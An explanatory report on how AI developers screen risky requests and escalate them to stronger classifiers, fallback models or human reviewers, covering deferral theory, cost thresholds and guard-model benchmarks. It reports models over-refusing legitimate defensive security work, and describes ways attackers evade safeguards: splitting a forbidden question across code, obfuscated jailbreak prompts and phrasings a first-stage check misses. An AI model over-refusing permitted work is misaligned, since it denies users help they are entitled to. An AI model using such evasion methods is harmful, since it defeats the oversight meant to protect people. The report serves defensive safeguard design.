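# Training AI models to recognize risky requests and escalate them to stronger safeguards

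## What it means to escalate a risky request

Answering some requests to an AI system could help a person do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. The system can answer such a request, refuse it, or escalate it, which means passing it to a stronger safeguard such as a more accurate classifier, a more restricted model or a human reviewer. Developers escalate because their best checks are too slow or too expensive to run on every request, so a cheaper first check has to select the small share that needs them.

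Methods for escalating requests come from older work in machine learning. In selective prediction, a model abstains on inputs where it is likely to be wrong. Learning to defer trains a model together with a rule for handing cases to a given expert, such as a doctor. In a cascade of checks, each stage settles some cases and passes on the rest. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the cascade idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, whose first layer used little computation and quickly rejected most candidates. Researchers developed these methods for difficult inputs, and it is much less settled how well they work on dangerous ones, some of which are written by people trying to evade the check.

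### One request, three responses

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could be part of responsible patching or the first step in exploiting a system. The wording doesn't show which, and the model usually cannot check who is asking.

Most models answer ambiguous security questions. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 150 real security questions from a public question-and-answer site. On the 50 questions that experts had classed as ambiguous, the models gave the full help requested 75.3% of the time when asked directly. This helps attackers as well as defenders, and attackers gain more from more capable models.

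When a model refuses risky security requests, defenders lose help with legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused or watered down 12.2% of the prompts, and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. They refused 21.8% of prompts that included a statement such as "I'm on the blue team", compared with 11.6% of the rest. The exact rates have surely changed since then, but the problem remains, because an attacker can make the same claim.

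A partial answer is the usual compromise. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. The training reward multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for safety, so a clearly unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is. To show the problem with choosing only between answering in full and refusing, the paper compares two prompts about igniting fireworks material electrically. An earlier model, o3, answered the first in full and refused the second, which asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words. Partial answers work well when the harm lies in the detail and the user can do without it. They suit the code request poorly, because a list of flaws is of little use without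 their locations.

Escalating a risky request means sending it to a stronger check before deciding whether to answer. The user may notice only a pause. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a response may take longer while an automated check runs, after which the answer continues or the product withholds it. Anthropic compares this to passing a customer on to a manager. If the first check flags a harmless request by mistake, escalation causes a delay and uses some extra computing, whereas before, the user would have received no answer.

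A company can handle the same request differently depending on the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in June 2026, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 treated requests to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous, blocked them, and sent them to an older model. On the less capable Opus 5, users can scan source code for flaws, but requests to generate exploits may go to an older model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

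### Where the decision sits and where the request goes

The first stage is the component that screens all traffic and selects which requests to escalate. The second stage is the safeguard that receives those requests.

A developer can build the first stage from a guard model, a separate language model trained to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. A guard model works alongside any answering model, but it adds a model call to every request. A probe needs far less computation. It is a small classifier that uses the answering model's internal activations, the numbers that model already computes as it processes text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found that its probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models at the same monitoring task, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

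A router can also make the decision when it chooses which model will serve a request, before any model answers. Companies mostly install routers to save money, but *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) argues that a router is also a safety policy, because it determines how much competence and oversight each request receives. Finally, the answering model can decide whether to escalate, for instance by rating the safety of the conversation it has just had. This needs no extra component, but it leaves the judgment to the model that an attacker is trying to manipulate.

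These options differ more in timing than in cost. A router acts before there is any answer to inspect, and some requests look harmful only later. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a harmless-looking program and told the model to piece it together. Often the attack became detectable only once the model had started to reply. The paper's remedy was a classifier that checks the request and the answer together while the model is still writing.

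Second stages vary more widely. Some return a verdict:

- A larger or better-trained classifier can look again at what the first stage flagged.
- Specialised guard models can divide the work by type of threat. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) takes this route on the ground that one guard model blurs unlike rules together; an agent that deletes emails without permission breaks a rule of agent safety and may break no rule about content.
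- A reasoning monitor is a language model that works through the conversation at length before judging it. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes using the reasoning abilities of its models to detect biological misuse, in combination with human reviewers.
- A person can decide. People are slow and costly, and their review often covers an account's activity over time. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns business customers that they may temporarily lose access to a model while a review of suspicious activity runs.

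Other forms of escalation still give the user an answer. The developer can send the request to a model of similar ability that works under stricter rules, or to a less capable fallback model, and that model answers instead of the one the user chose. With Fable 5, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. After a false alarm, the user therefore still gets an answer, though one of somewhat lower quality.

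A stronger safeguard lets less harm through for the same amount of harmless work blocked, and it need not be a stronger model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the request goes to a fallback model, Opus 5, because Opus 5 cannot give a malicious user as much help. Routers built to save money send easy requests to the cheap model and hard ones to the best. Applying that rule to a dangerous request would give the attacker the most capable assistant available. Among classifiers, too, size does not reliably predict strength. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark of guard models, the 3-billion-parameter version of a guard called Granite Guardian beat the 5-billion-parameter version on average F1, a score that falls with both missed harms and false alarms.

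### Difficulty, uncertainty and risk

Much of the research on routing concerns difficulty, meaning whether the model will get a request wrong. This differs from uncertainty, which is whether the model's behaviour, such as disagreement among its repeated answers, suggests that it may be wrong. It also differs from risk, which is how likely a bad outcome is and how bad it would be.

A first stage that escalated requests based on difficulty would misjudge which ones are risky. Any current chatbot could write a message that poses as a customer's bank and asks for a password, with no sign of uncertainty, so the first stage would let that request through even though the message is a tool for fraud. It would also send a request to prove an unsolved conjecture in number theory to the stronger safeguard, because the model would very probably fail, although a failed proof hurts nobody.

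Difficulty and uncertainty also don't always match. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates this with HotpotQA, a set of test questions labeled easy, medium or hard. A question labeled "easy" can still leave a model uncertain if its web search returns incomplete or conflicting snippets. The opposite case is worse for safety, because when a model is confidently wrong, the first stage sees no uncertainty that would prompt it to escalate.

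The word "hard" is also ambiguous, since a request can be hard to answer or hard to judge. *SafeRoute* (2025), which chooses between a small and a large guard model, uses the second sense: it treats a case as hard when the small guard labels it wrongly and the large one labels it correctly. The fraudulent bank message is easy both to write and to judge, while the code request is easy to answer but hard to judge. A larger guard model may not judge the code request any better, because the judgment depends on who is asking, and the text does not include that.

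Risk has several components. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes to detect high-stakes conversations, whose text indicates that the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. A patient asking about treatment is in a high-stakes conversation but has done nothing wrong, so a developer cannot decide whom to stop from the stakes alone. Yuan and colleagues graded unsafe answers by combining the worst-case severity of the harm with its likelihood, so a moderate but unlikely harm counted as low. Abbas and colleagues want routers to weigh the consequence of an error as well as its probability. For harms that nobody can sensibly put a value on, they would cap the probability regardless of savings elsewhere.

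Uncertainty can help a model decide when to escalate, but it is a poor trigger by itself. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the best rule is to defer to an expert when the expert's expected loss plus the penalty for asking is lower than the model's own expected loss, which is often not when the model is most uncertain.

### What a low base rate does to a two-stage check

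In the simplest design, the first stage gives each request a risk score, which is its estimate of the probability that the request is harmful. The system escalates requests that score above a threshold. The score doesn't measure severity, so designers have to account for it elsewhere, usually in how they set the threshold. The escalation rate is the share of all traffic that goes to the second stage. A false alarm is a harmless request that the system escalates or blocks, and a miss is a harmful one that it fails to escalate or fails to stop. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through, and calls this trade-off a "safety margin."

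Harmful requests are rare, so suppose that 1,000 requests in a million are harmful. The first stage correctly escalates 95% of those and mistakenly escalates 5% of the rest. The second stage then blocks 90% of the harmful requests that reach it and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Let through by the first stage | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |
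| Escalated | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| Stopped by the second stage | 855 | about 500 | about 1,355 |

A first stage that correctly classifies 95% of harmful requests and 95% of harmless ones thus flags 50,900 requests, of which fewer than 2% (950) are harmful. If it blocked everything it flagged, nearly 50,000 harmless requests would go unanswered. The second stage reduces that number to about 500. Having people review every flagged request would take about 1,700 hours at two minutes each.

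The system stops 855 of the 1,000 harmful requests (0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%). The second stage misses 95 of the remaining 145, and better classifiers or more careful reviewers could reduce that number. The first stage never escalates the other 50, so even a perfect second stage would stop only 950. The first stage's catch rate therefore limits the share of harmful requests that the whole system can stop.

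Raising that ceiling requires improving the first stage or lowering its threshold. Suppose a lower threshold catches 99% of harmful requests but also flags 20% of harmless ones. The system now stops 891 harmful requests, 36 more than before, but the second stage has to examine about 150,000 more requests. Whether the gain justifies the extra work depends on how much harm each missed request would cause.

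The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations when they held false alarms to 1%. A first stage with those rates would miss 570 of the 1,000 harmful requests in the worked example, and no later stage would check them. They concluded that such a probe could not be used alone where false alarms directly affect users, but could serve as a first filter with a much higher false-alarm rate. The cascade of Cunningham and colleagues closely resembles the worked example. Over a month of live traffic, its probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system refused 0.05% of all exchanges, or roughly one in 110 of those escalated.

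Low base rates also distort the scores themselves. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about two in a hundred requests with a score of 0.02 are harmful. (Engineers also use "calibrating" to mean moving a classifier's threshold until it refuses, say, 0.1% of ordinary conversations, but this doesn't make the scores more accurate.) Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on test data in which half the requests are harmful. A score of 0.9 then means the odds that a request is harmful are 9 to 1. If the classifier is moved to traffic with one harmful request for every 999 harmless ones, and nothing else changes, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, a probability of just under 1%.

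## Theory: when a request should be passed on

Whether a request with a risk score of just under 1% should be passed on for a second check depends on how harmful a mistake would be and how burdensome the check would be. The standard rule for weighing the two comes from C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which dealt with pattern recognition systems that could reject an input instead of guessing.

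### Rejecting, abstaining and deferring

Suppose that a wrong label has a loss of 1, a right label has a loss of 0, and a rejection, where the system declines to label the request, has a loss of c, which is less than one half. The expected loss of a guess is the probability that it is wrong, so the system should reject whenever that probability exceeds c. For two classes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes Chow's rule as three ranges. When the rule is applied to requests, the system labels a request harmful if the probability of harm is above 1 − c, labels it harmless if the probability is below c, and rejects it in between. With c = 0.2, it rejects requests whose probability of harm is between 0.2 and 0.8. The exact probability matters only near those two boundaries, since requests at 0.88 and 0.96 get the same label.

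Chow's rule is optimal when the probabilities are exact. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against using it when a system estimates its confidence from data, as every classifier in this field does. In this form, the rule also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

Selective prediction replaces the costs with a target error rate. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a selective classifier as a pair: a classifier f, and a selection function g that equals 1 when f answers and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs that f answers. Selective risk is the average loss on those inputs alone:

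coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

The risk-coverage curve plots a system's error rate on the inputs it answers against the fraction of inputs it answers. A system that answers only when it is very confident makes fewer errors but answers fewer inputs, and the loss of coverage can be large. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that for linear classifiers, under some data distributions, any learner that guarantees zero errors must reject every input.

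The tradeoff is much better on ordinary tasks. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) used a trained image classifier's largest output probability as its confidence. It then used labeled examples to find a confidence cutoff with a statistical guarantee that, with 99.9% probability, the error would stay below a chosen target. On ImageNet, a large image recognition benchmark, one network could answer about 59% of test images with a guaranteed error of at most 2%, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among its top five guesses. When the first guess had to be right, coverage at the same error fell to 26%.

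But average error is a poor target when harm is rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier that labels everything harmless has an error rate of 0.1% at full coverage. It would meet the 2% target while missing every harmful request. Geifman and El-Yaniv left controlling false positives and false negatives separately to future work.

Neither approach considers that whoever handles a rejected input may handle it badly. To account for this, *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaces the fixed penalty for rejecting an input with the loss of whoever takes over. The paper proves that this makes no difference if that decision-maker's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for an expert who is never wrong. Otherwise, it can reverse the decision about whether to pass a case on. In the paper's example, a model that detects melanoma is poor at recognizing the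 unpigmented kind. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should give its own answer even when its confidence is low.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the exact rule for the case where all errors cost the same and asking is free. The system should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier:

largest P(label | x) ≤ P(expert is right | x)

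A classifier that is right 70% of the time on some type of case should keep those cases if the expert is right on only 60% of them. The expert may have information that the classifier lacks, such as another medical test, which raises the expert's accuracy.

Learning this rule from data takes some care. The obvious goal, the number of mistakes the whole system makes, is computationally hard to minimize directly, so designers train on a more tractable substitute called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag gave the network one extra output, for deferring, alongside its outputs for the labels. The loss on each training example is

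−log q(correct label) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] · log q(defer)

where q is the share of probability that the network gives to each output. When the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, and training pushes the network toward the correct label. When the expert was right, training also pushes it toward deferring. At the minimum, each label's output is proportional to the probability of that label, and the deferral output is proportional, by the same factor, to the probability that the expert is right. Choosing the largest output then reproduces the optimal rule.

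A surrogate loss is consistent if whatever minimizes its expected value also minimizes the expected number of mistakes. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves a bound for a related loss that also covers imperfect training. The system's excess error is at most a constant times the square root of the excess surrogate loss, so halving the bound on the excess error requires cutting the excess surrogate loss to a quarter.

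Consistency assumes that training can choose among all possible functions, but a real first stage may be a small linear probe. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes a 2023 result showing that training with earlier consistent losses can fail to find a good linear classifier and deferral rule, even when a pair with zero error exists. Newer losses also have guarantees for restricted classes of functions like these, but only if a perfect pair exists. Such a pair is unlikely to exist for requests whose harmfulness depends on who is asking.

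The practical benefit of training the two parts together varies. With only 2,000 training images, Mozannar and Sontag's joint method reached 70% accuracy, compared with 62% for a system that trained the classifier and a model of the expert separately. On a set of 24,783 tweets, some of them hate speech or offensive language, the two methods performed almost equally well. Overall accuracy does not show how errors differ between groups, however. In the tweet experiment, the classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English at a rate 23 percentage points higher than other tweets. When it deferred to a simulated moderator by comparing confidence scores, the gap for the whole system grew to 45 points, although the moderator was equally accurate on both groups.

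### A threshold for dangerous requests

A developer who already has a second stage mainly has to decide what to send it. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows the cost of deferring to include a fixed fee for consulting the expert as well as the expert's errors. For dangerous requests, the two kinds of error also need separate prices. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, and let

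- H be the cost of answering a harmful request,
- F be the cost of blocking a harmless one,
- e be the cost of running the second check,
- β be the share of harmful requests that the second stage misses, and
- α be the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks.

If the system answers a request without escalating it, the expected cost is pH. If it escalates the request, it pays e for certain, H if the request is harmful and the second stage misses it, and F if the request is harmless and the second stage blocks it. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

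pH > e + pβH + (1 − p)αF

and collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

p > (e + αF) / ((1 − β)H + αF)

Suppose that a second check carries a loss of 1, a false block a loss of 20 and a harm a loss of 10,000. As in the earlier worked example, the second stage misses 10% of harmful requests (β = 0.1) and blocks 1% of harmless ones (α = 0.01). A request should then be passed on if its probability of being harmful is above 1.2 / 9,000.2, or about 1 in 7,500, so even a request that is 99.98% likely to be harmless is worth a second check.

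Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to order a test. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived a "testing" threshold, below which the doctor should neither test nor treat, and a higher one, above which the doctor should treat without testing. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, include the harm of the test itself, which corresponds to e. The equivalent of treating without a test is blocking a request outright, and this is cheaper than escalating when

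p > ((1 − α)F − e) / (βH + (1 − α)F)

which is about 1.8% with the same numbers. Above that level, the 10% of harmful requests that the second stage would miss cost more than the extra false blocks. A better second stage deserves more of the traffic: if it missed only 1% of harmful requests, the upper threshold would rise to about 16%. An expensive one deserves less. A check that cost 10 would be worth running only above 1 in 880, and one that cost 20 would never be worth running, because blocking a harmless request costs no more than that.

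If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the average request's probability of being harmful is well above the escalation threshold of 1 in 7,500. A first stage that could not distinguish between requests should therefore escalate all of them. A first stage is useful if it can identify requests that are much safer than average, so that the second stage can skip them. The table applies the costs to a million requests, using the two first stages from the earlier example.

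| | Harmful requests answered | Second checks | Harmless requests blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 million |
| Escalate everything | 100 | 1,000,000 | 9,990 | 2.2 million |
| First stage flags 95% of harmful and 5% of harmless requests | 145 | 50,900 | about 500 | 1.51 million |
| First stage flags 99% of harmful and 20% of harmless requests | 109 | 200,790 | about 2,000 | 1.33 million |

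The lower threshold in the last row adds about 180,000 to the cost of second checks and false blocks. This is worthwhile if each of the 36 extra harms it prevents would cost more than about 5,000.

The formula also implies that a risk score has to be accurate near the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 7,500, confusing a probability of 30% with one of 90% doesn't change the decision, but confusing 1 in 1,000 with 1 in 10,000 does. Common ways of measuring calibration can easily miss such errors. A test that sorts scores into ten equal bins puts everything below 0.1 into one bin, and a model that gives risk in whole percentages can't express anything between 0 and 1%, which is 75 times the threshold. Proper scoring rules, which reward a model for giving its actual probability estimates, can help in training, but the results still need to be checked, which takes a lot of data. Among requests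 that are truly at the threshold, 190,000 would contain only about 25 harmful ones, which would leave a standard error of about 20% on the estimated rate.

Calibration is not strictly necessary, because a selection rule only needs scores that rank inputs correctly, as Geifman and El-Yaniv point out. A developer with a good ranking can look for the right cutoff directly, but finding it takes the same rare harmful examples that calibration needs.

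### When confidence is a good enough signal

Many cascades use a simpler rule and escalate whenever the first model is unsure of its answer. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out when this is good enough. If all errors cost the same and calling the second model costs c, the optimal rule is to call it when

P(second model is right | x) − P(first model is right | x) > c

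A confidence rule uses only the first model's probability. It does as well as the optimal rule if ranking inputs by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by that model's advantage over the second. This holds, for instance, when the second model is equally likely to be right on every input. Jitkrittum and colleagues used image classifiers to show three situations in which the confidence rule fails.

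A rule that passes on requests when the first model has low confidence can work poorly if the second model is a specialist. One experiment paired a small general classifier with a larger one trained on every dog image in ImageNet but only a few percent of the other images. The rule sent the specialist any image on which the small model had low confidence, including images without dogs, on which the specialist did worse. A biology classifier would have the same problem if it received every low-confidence request, including those about malware.

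Labels may also be noisy. When the researchers gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 classes out of 100, the small model had low confidence on images from those classes, so the confidence rule escalated them. The larger model could not predict the random labels either, so escalating them wasted computation. Safety labels are similarly noisy when experts disagree about whether a request is harmful.

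Finally, the data may change between training and use. The researchers trained both models on data in which some classes had a tenth as many images as others, then tested them on equal numbers of images from each class. The larger model did better on the rare classes, but the small model's confidence was a poor predictor of which images would benefit from being passed on. A new method of attack resembles a rare class, because the first stage was trained on few examples of it.

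Their remedy was a small extra network that predicts, from the first model's outputs, when the second model will be right and the first wrong. It beat the confidence rule in all three situations. However, it overfit in one test with a less specialized dog classifier, even though its two hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units.

Results with language models fit this analysis. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) found that cascades of two language models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best choice of a single model, on average across five benchmarks. Adding more models helped mainly when the confidence score reflected the current model's mistakes but not later models' mistakes. If the score only tracks how hard a question is, the cascade will escalate questions that every model gets wrong. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, sending more requests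 from a probe to a language model lowered the error rate up to a point, after which the rate rose again, though these measurements were highly uncertain.

Escalation can add harm. *False Floors* (2026) tested cascades that send a request from a cheap model to a fixed alternative when the request looks risky. In one case, this cut the harm rate from 5.9% to 0.3%. In twelve others, escalation raised the rate from zero with the cheap model alone to about 0.3%.

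### Confident misses

A first-stage safety check already estimates the probability of harm, so "unsure" usually means a score near the middle of the scale. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes a monitor that starts with a low-compute linear probe and adds more powerful terms only while the score lies between a cutoff τ and 1 − τ. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a pipeline that escalates requests whose scores lie within a set margin of 0.5, such as those between 0.35 and 0.65 for a margin of 0.15.

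Suppose such a first stage gives a harmful request a score of 0.02. It is 98% confident that the request is harmless, so the system answers without a second check. With the values used above, answering a request at that level of risk has an expected loss of 200, while a check has a loss of 1. The first stage is most confident about its lowest scores, so the harmful requests it misjudges most badly never reach the second stage. The second stage instead checks requests scored near 0.5, which the system should have blocked.

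Chow's rule would put the band for escalation around 0.5 only if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad. If a missed harm is 500 times as bad as a false block, the band runs from about 0.013% to 1.8%. Designers can move the band, but *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* illustrates how extending it to the lowest scores adds running time. Around a decision threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 escalates scores from 0.10 to 0.20. A margin of 0.15 escalates all scores from 0 to 0.30, and the second stage then takes up most of the running time.

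Escalating by risk therefore catches harmful requests with low scores, but not those with extremely low ones. If the first stage gives a harmful request a score of one in a million, the system will answer it under any practical threshold. A low score is reassuring only if the first stage scores that kind of request accurately. *False Floors* found that the model that had seemed safest did badly on requests written to avoid its flag. When it failed to flag one of these requests, harm followed 82% of the time.

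### Errors that both stages share

The threshold formula uses the second stage's error rates on the requests that the first stage might escalate. These rates may be much higher than the second stage's average error rates. A request that fools the first stage with innocent wording may fool the second in the same way.

In the earlier example, lowering the first stage's threshold sent 40 more harmful requests to the second stage. If the second stage catches 90% of them, as it does with the others, the system stops 36 more. If it catches only half, because it misses the same kinds of requests as the first stage, the system stops 20 more. The extra checks and false blocks cost about 180,000 in either case, so the change barely pays for itself at a 50% catch rate and would lose money at 40%.

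The two stages also tend to raise false alarms on the same requests. The harmless requests that reach the second stage are those that resemble risky ones, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses, so a developer who measures α on ordinary traffic will probably underestimate it. If α were 30% on escalated requests instead of 1%, the threshold would rise from 1 in 7,500 to about 1 in 1,300.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models with the same architecture in a larger comparison of 349 models. More accurate models also agreed more often when both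 were wrong, even if they came from different companies, so upgrading both stages may make their errors overlap more.

These figures are indirect evidence about safeguards. With only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", two classifiers that are both wrong about a request always agree, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong about the same request. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of its 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Adding more models of the same kind did not help, because they got the same questions wrong.

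A second stage therefore helps most when it has information that the first lacks, such as an account's history.

### Where safety traffic departs from the theory

These results assume that the requests a system receives come from the same distribution as the examples used to tune it. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee depends on this, as do conformal guarantees, a related way of bounding error rates. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) applies the idea to a safety probe backed by a larger model. A developer can cap the number of calls to the larger model, or set a required level of safety and minimize the calls. Both options treat requests as independent draws from one unchanging distribution, but real traffic changes when a company releases a new model, attracts new users or blocks requests that people then try to rephrase.

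The theory also assumes that someone knows how bad each outcome would be. Geifman and El-Yaniv doubted that anyone could put a meaningful number on the harm of disengaging a car's autopilot, and the harm from a biological weapon is even harder to estimate. Even in medicine, where the outcomes are better known, calculated thresholds differ widely from doctors' judgments. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) found that the calculated threshold for treating tuberculosis was a probability of 2–3%, while doctors put it at 20–50%.

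A developer can fix the escalation rate instead of deciding how bad a harm is relative to a second check. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) takes a similar approach by limiting how often the classifier may reject. However, Jitkrittum and colleagues show that each such limit corresponds to some penalty for deferring, so the developer still makes that comparison implicitly. With the other numbers unchanged, a company whose budget lets it escalate only requests above 1% risk is acting as if a harm were about 130 times as bad as a second check, instead of 10,000 times.

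The assumption that fails most seriously is that nobody chooses inputs to defeat the system. El-Yaniv and Wiener's analysis includes an adversary who knows the learning method and picks the worst possible distribution, but who must pick it before training and cannot change it afterwards. An adaptive attacker acts after training and can keep trying. Suppose the first stage always misses a certain odd phrasing, which appears in one in a million ordinary requests. The phrasing has almost no effect on the measured miss rate, and a guarantee about average error can hold despite it. But an attacker who discovers the phrasing can use it in every request, and the first stage will miss them all. Researchers have begun to study learning to defer under attack, including in 2025 work that *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites, but the standard guarantees do not cover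 adaptive attackers.

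## Benchmark experiments: routing between weak and strong safeguards

To test a two-stage check, researchers usually run a weak safeguard that uses little compute, a strong one that uses more, and a combination of the two on the same labeled requests. The combination includes a rule for deciding which requests to escalate to the strong safeguard. The requests are fixed in advance, so no attacker adapts to the system. When the test requests resemble the training data, escalating a small share of them often gives nearly the same accuracy as running the strong safeguard on all of them. On less familiar requests, the first stage can give wrong answers with high confidence and escalate too few.

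### Learning when a larger guard will help

*SafeRoute* paired a small guard model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, with one of two larger ones, Llama-Guard-3-8B or Granite-Guardian-3-8B. It used WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, some with a model's answer. On the test set, the small guard had an F1 score of 0.67 and the larger Llama guard 0.71. A perfect router, which would call the large guard only to correct the small one's errors, would reach 0.81 while escalating 5.1% of cases.

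The perfect router beats the large guard because the small guard is right in some cases where the large guard is wrong, and the router does not escalate those cases.

To train a real router, the researchers ran both guards on labeled examples and recorded which guards were right. An example gets the label 1 if the large guard is right and the small one is wrong. Every other example gets the label 0, including those both guards get wrong, because escalating it would gain nothing. In one example with the label 1, a user asks for the quickest way to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*. The small guard classified the exchange as harmful, and the large one correctly classified it as safe.

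Few examples have the label 1, so the researchers had a language model write seven paraphrases of each training example. They labeled the paraphrases in the same way and gave the router roughly equal numbers of both labels in each batch. The router is a three-layer network that takes as input the small guard's final-layer representation of the last token. The small guard uses the same representation for its own verdict, so routing adds little computation. If the router's score exceeds a threshold, the system calls the large guard.

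The simplest competing rule escalates when the small guard is unsure, meaning that the entropy of its prediction is above 0.5 bits. This corresponds to a probability of harm between about 11% and 89%. Three other rules apply the same cutoff after recalibrating the small guard's probabilities with temperature scaling (2017), contextual calibration (2021) or batch calibration (2024). The table gives each rule's average F1 over six benchmarks for identifying cases labeled 1.

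| Rule for escalating | Second stage: Llama-Guard-3-8B | Second stage: Granite-Guardian-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained router | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Entropy | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Entropy after contextual calibration | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Entropy after batch calibration | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Entropy after temperature scaling | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Surprisingly, recalibration made the rules worse. A calibrated probability indicates how often the small guard is wrong, but the labels also depend on whether the large guard is right. Temperature scaling probably also softened overconfident scores, pushing more cases past the fixed cutoff, so a different cutoff might have worked better.

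With an F1 of 0.50, a router that missed useful escalations as often as it made useless ones would catch half of the errors that the large guard could correct, and half of its escalations would be wasted. Even so, the system was about as accurate as the large guard when the second stage was Llama-Guard-3-8B, and it added less running time than any of the entropy rules. With Granite, entropy rules gained slightly more accuracy on two of the six benchmarks but called the large guard more often.

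*SafeRoute* also proves a bound on what routing mistakes cost:

loss with the router ≤ loss with a perfect router + M · √P(the router chooses wrongly)

Here M is the root mean square difference between the two guards' losses. Because of the square root, this bound tightens slowly as routing improves, as does the earlier bound for learning to defer.

The labels have two weaknesses when requests may be dangerous. They give correcting a false alarm, such as the one on the *Hitman* question, the same value as correcting a miss. They also train the router not to escalate cases that both guards get wrong. That makes sense if the large guard is the last resort, but the designers of a system with human reviewers would want those cases sent to the reviewers.

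The router's only input is the small guard's representation, so it has no direct information about what the large guard will do. Adding the large guard's representations made the router more accurate, but it also made the system slower than running the large guard on every prompt. The router called the large guard most often on prompts that used persuasion techniques. It called it less often on prompts from GCG, a well-known automated attack, perhaps because the small guard's training data included many GCG examples.

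### Escalating near the decision boundary

Other cascades need no trained router, because they escalate any prompt that scores near the decision boundary. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* tested one called GuardChain, which screens for jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model past its safety training. A filter first checks for fixed text patterns typical of attacks. LightGBM, a set of decision trees that runs on an ordinary processor, then scores the prompt from its word frequencies. GuardChain blocks prompts that score above the band described earlier, from 0.35 to 0.65, and allows those that score below it. Prompts within the band go to Mamba-130M, a small neural network that needs a graphics processor.

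The researchers collected 43,523 prompts from nine public sources, 55% of them malicious, and built three tests. The familiar test mixed all nine sources and split them at random. The obfuscated test altered the same prompts with swapped letters, typing errors and invisible characters. For the unfamiliar test, the researchers trained LightGBM on four sources and tested it on prompts from the other five.

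| Test | F1, LightGBM alone | F1, Mamba alone | F1, full cascade | Prompts reaching Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.968 | 0.960 | 0.911 | 1.9% |
| Obfuscated | 0.948 | 0.927 | 0.942 | 3.8% |
| Unfamiliar | 0.412 | 0.981 | 0.573 | 20.3% |

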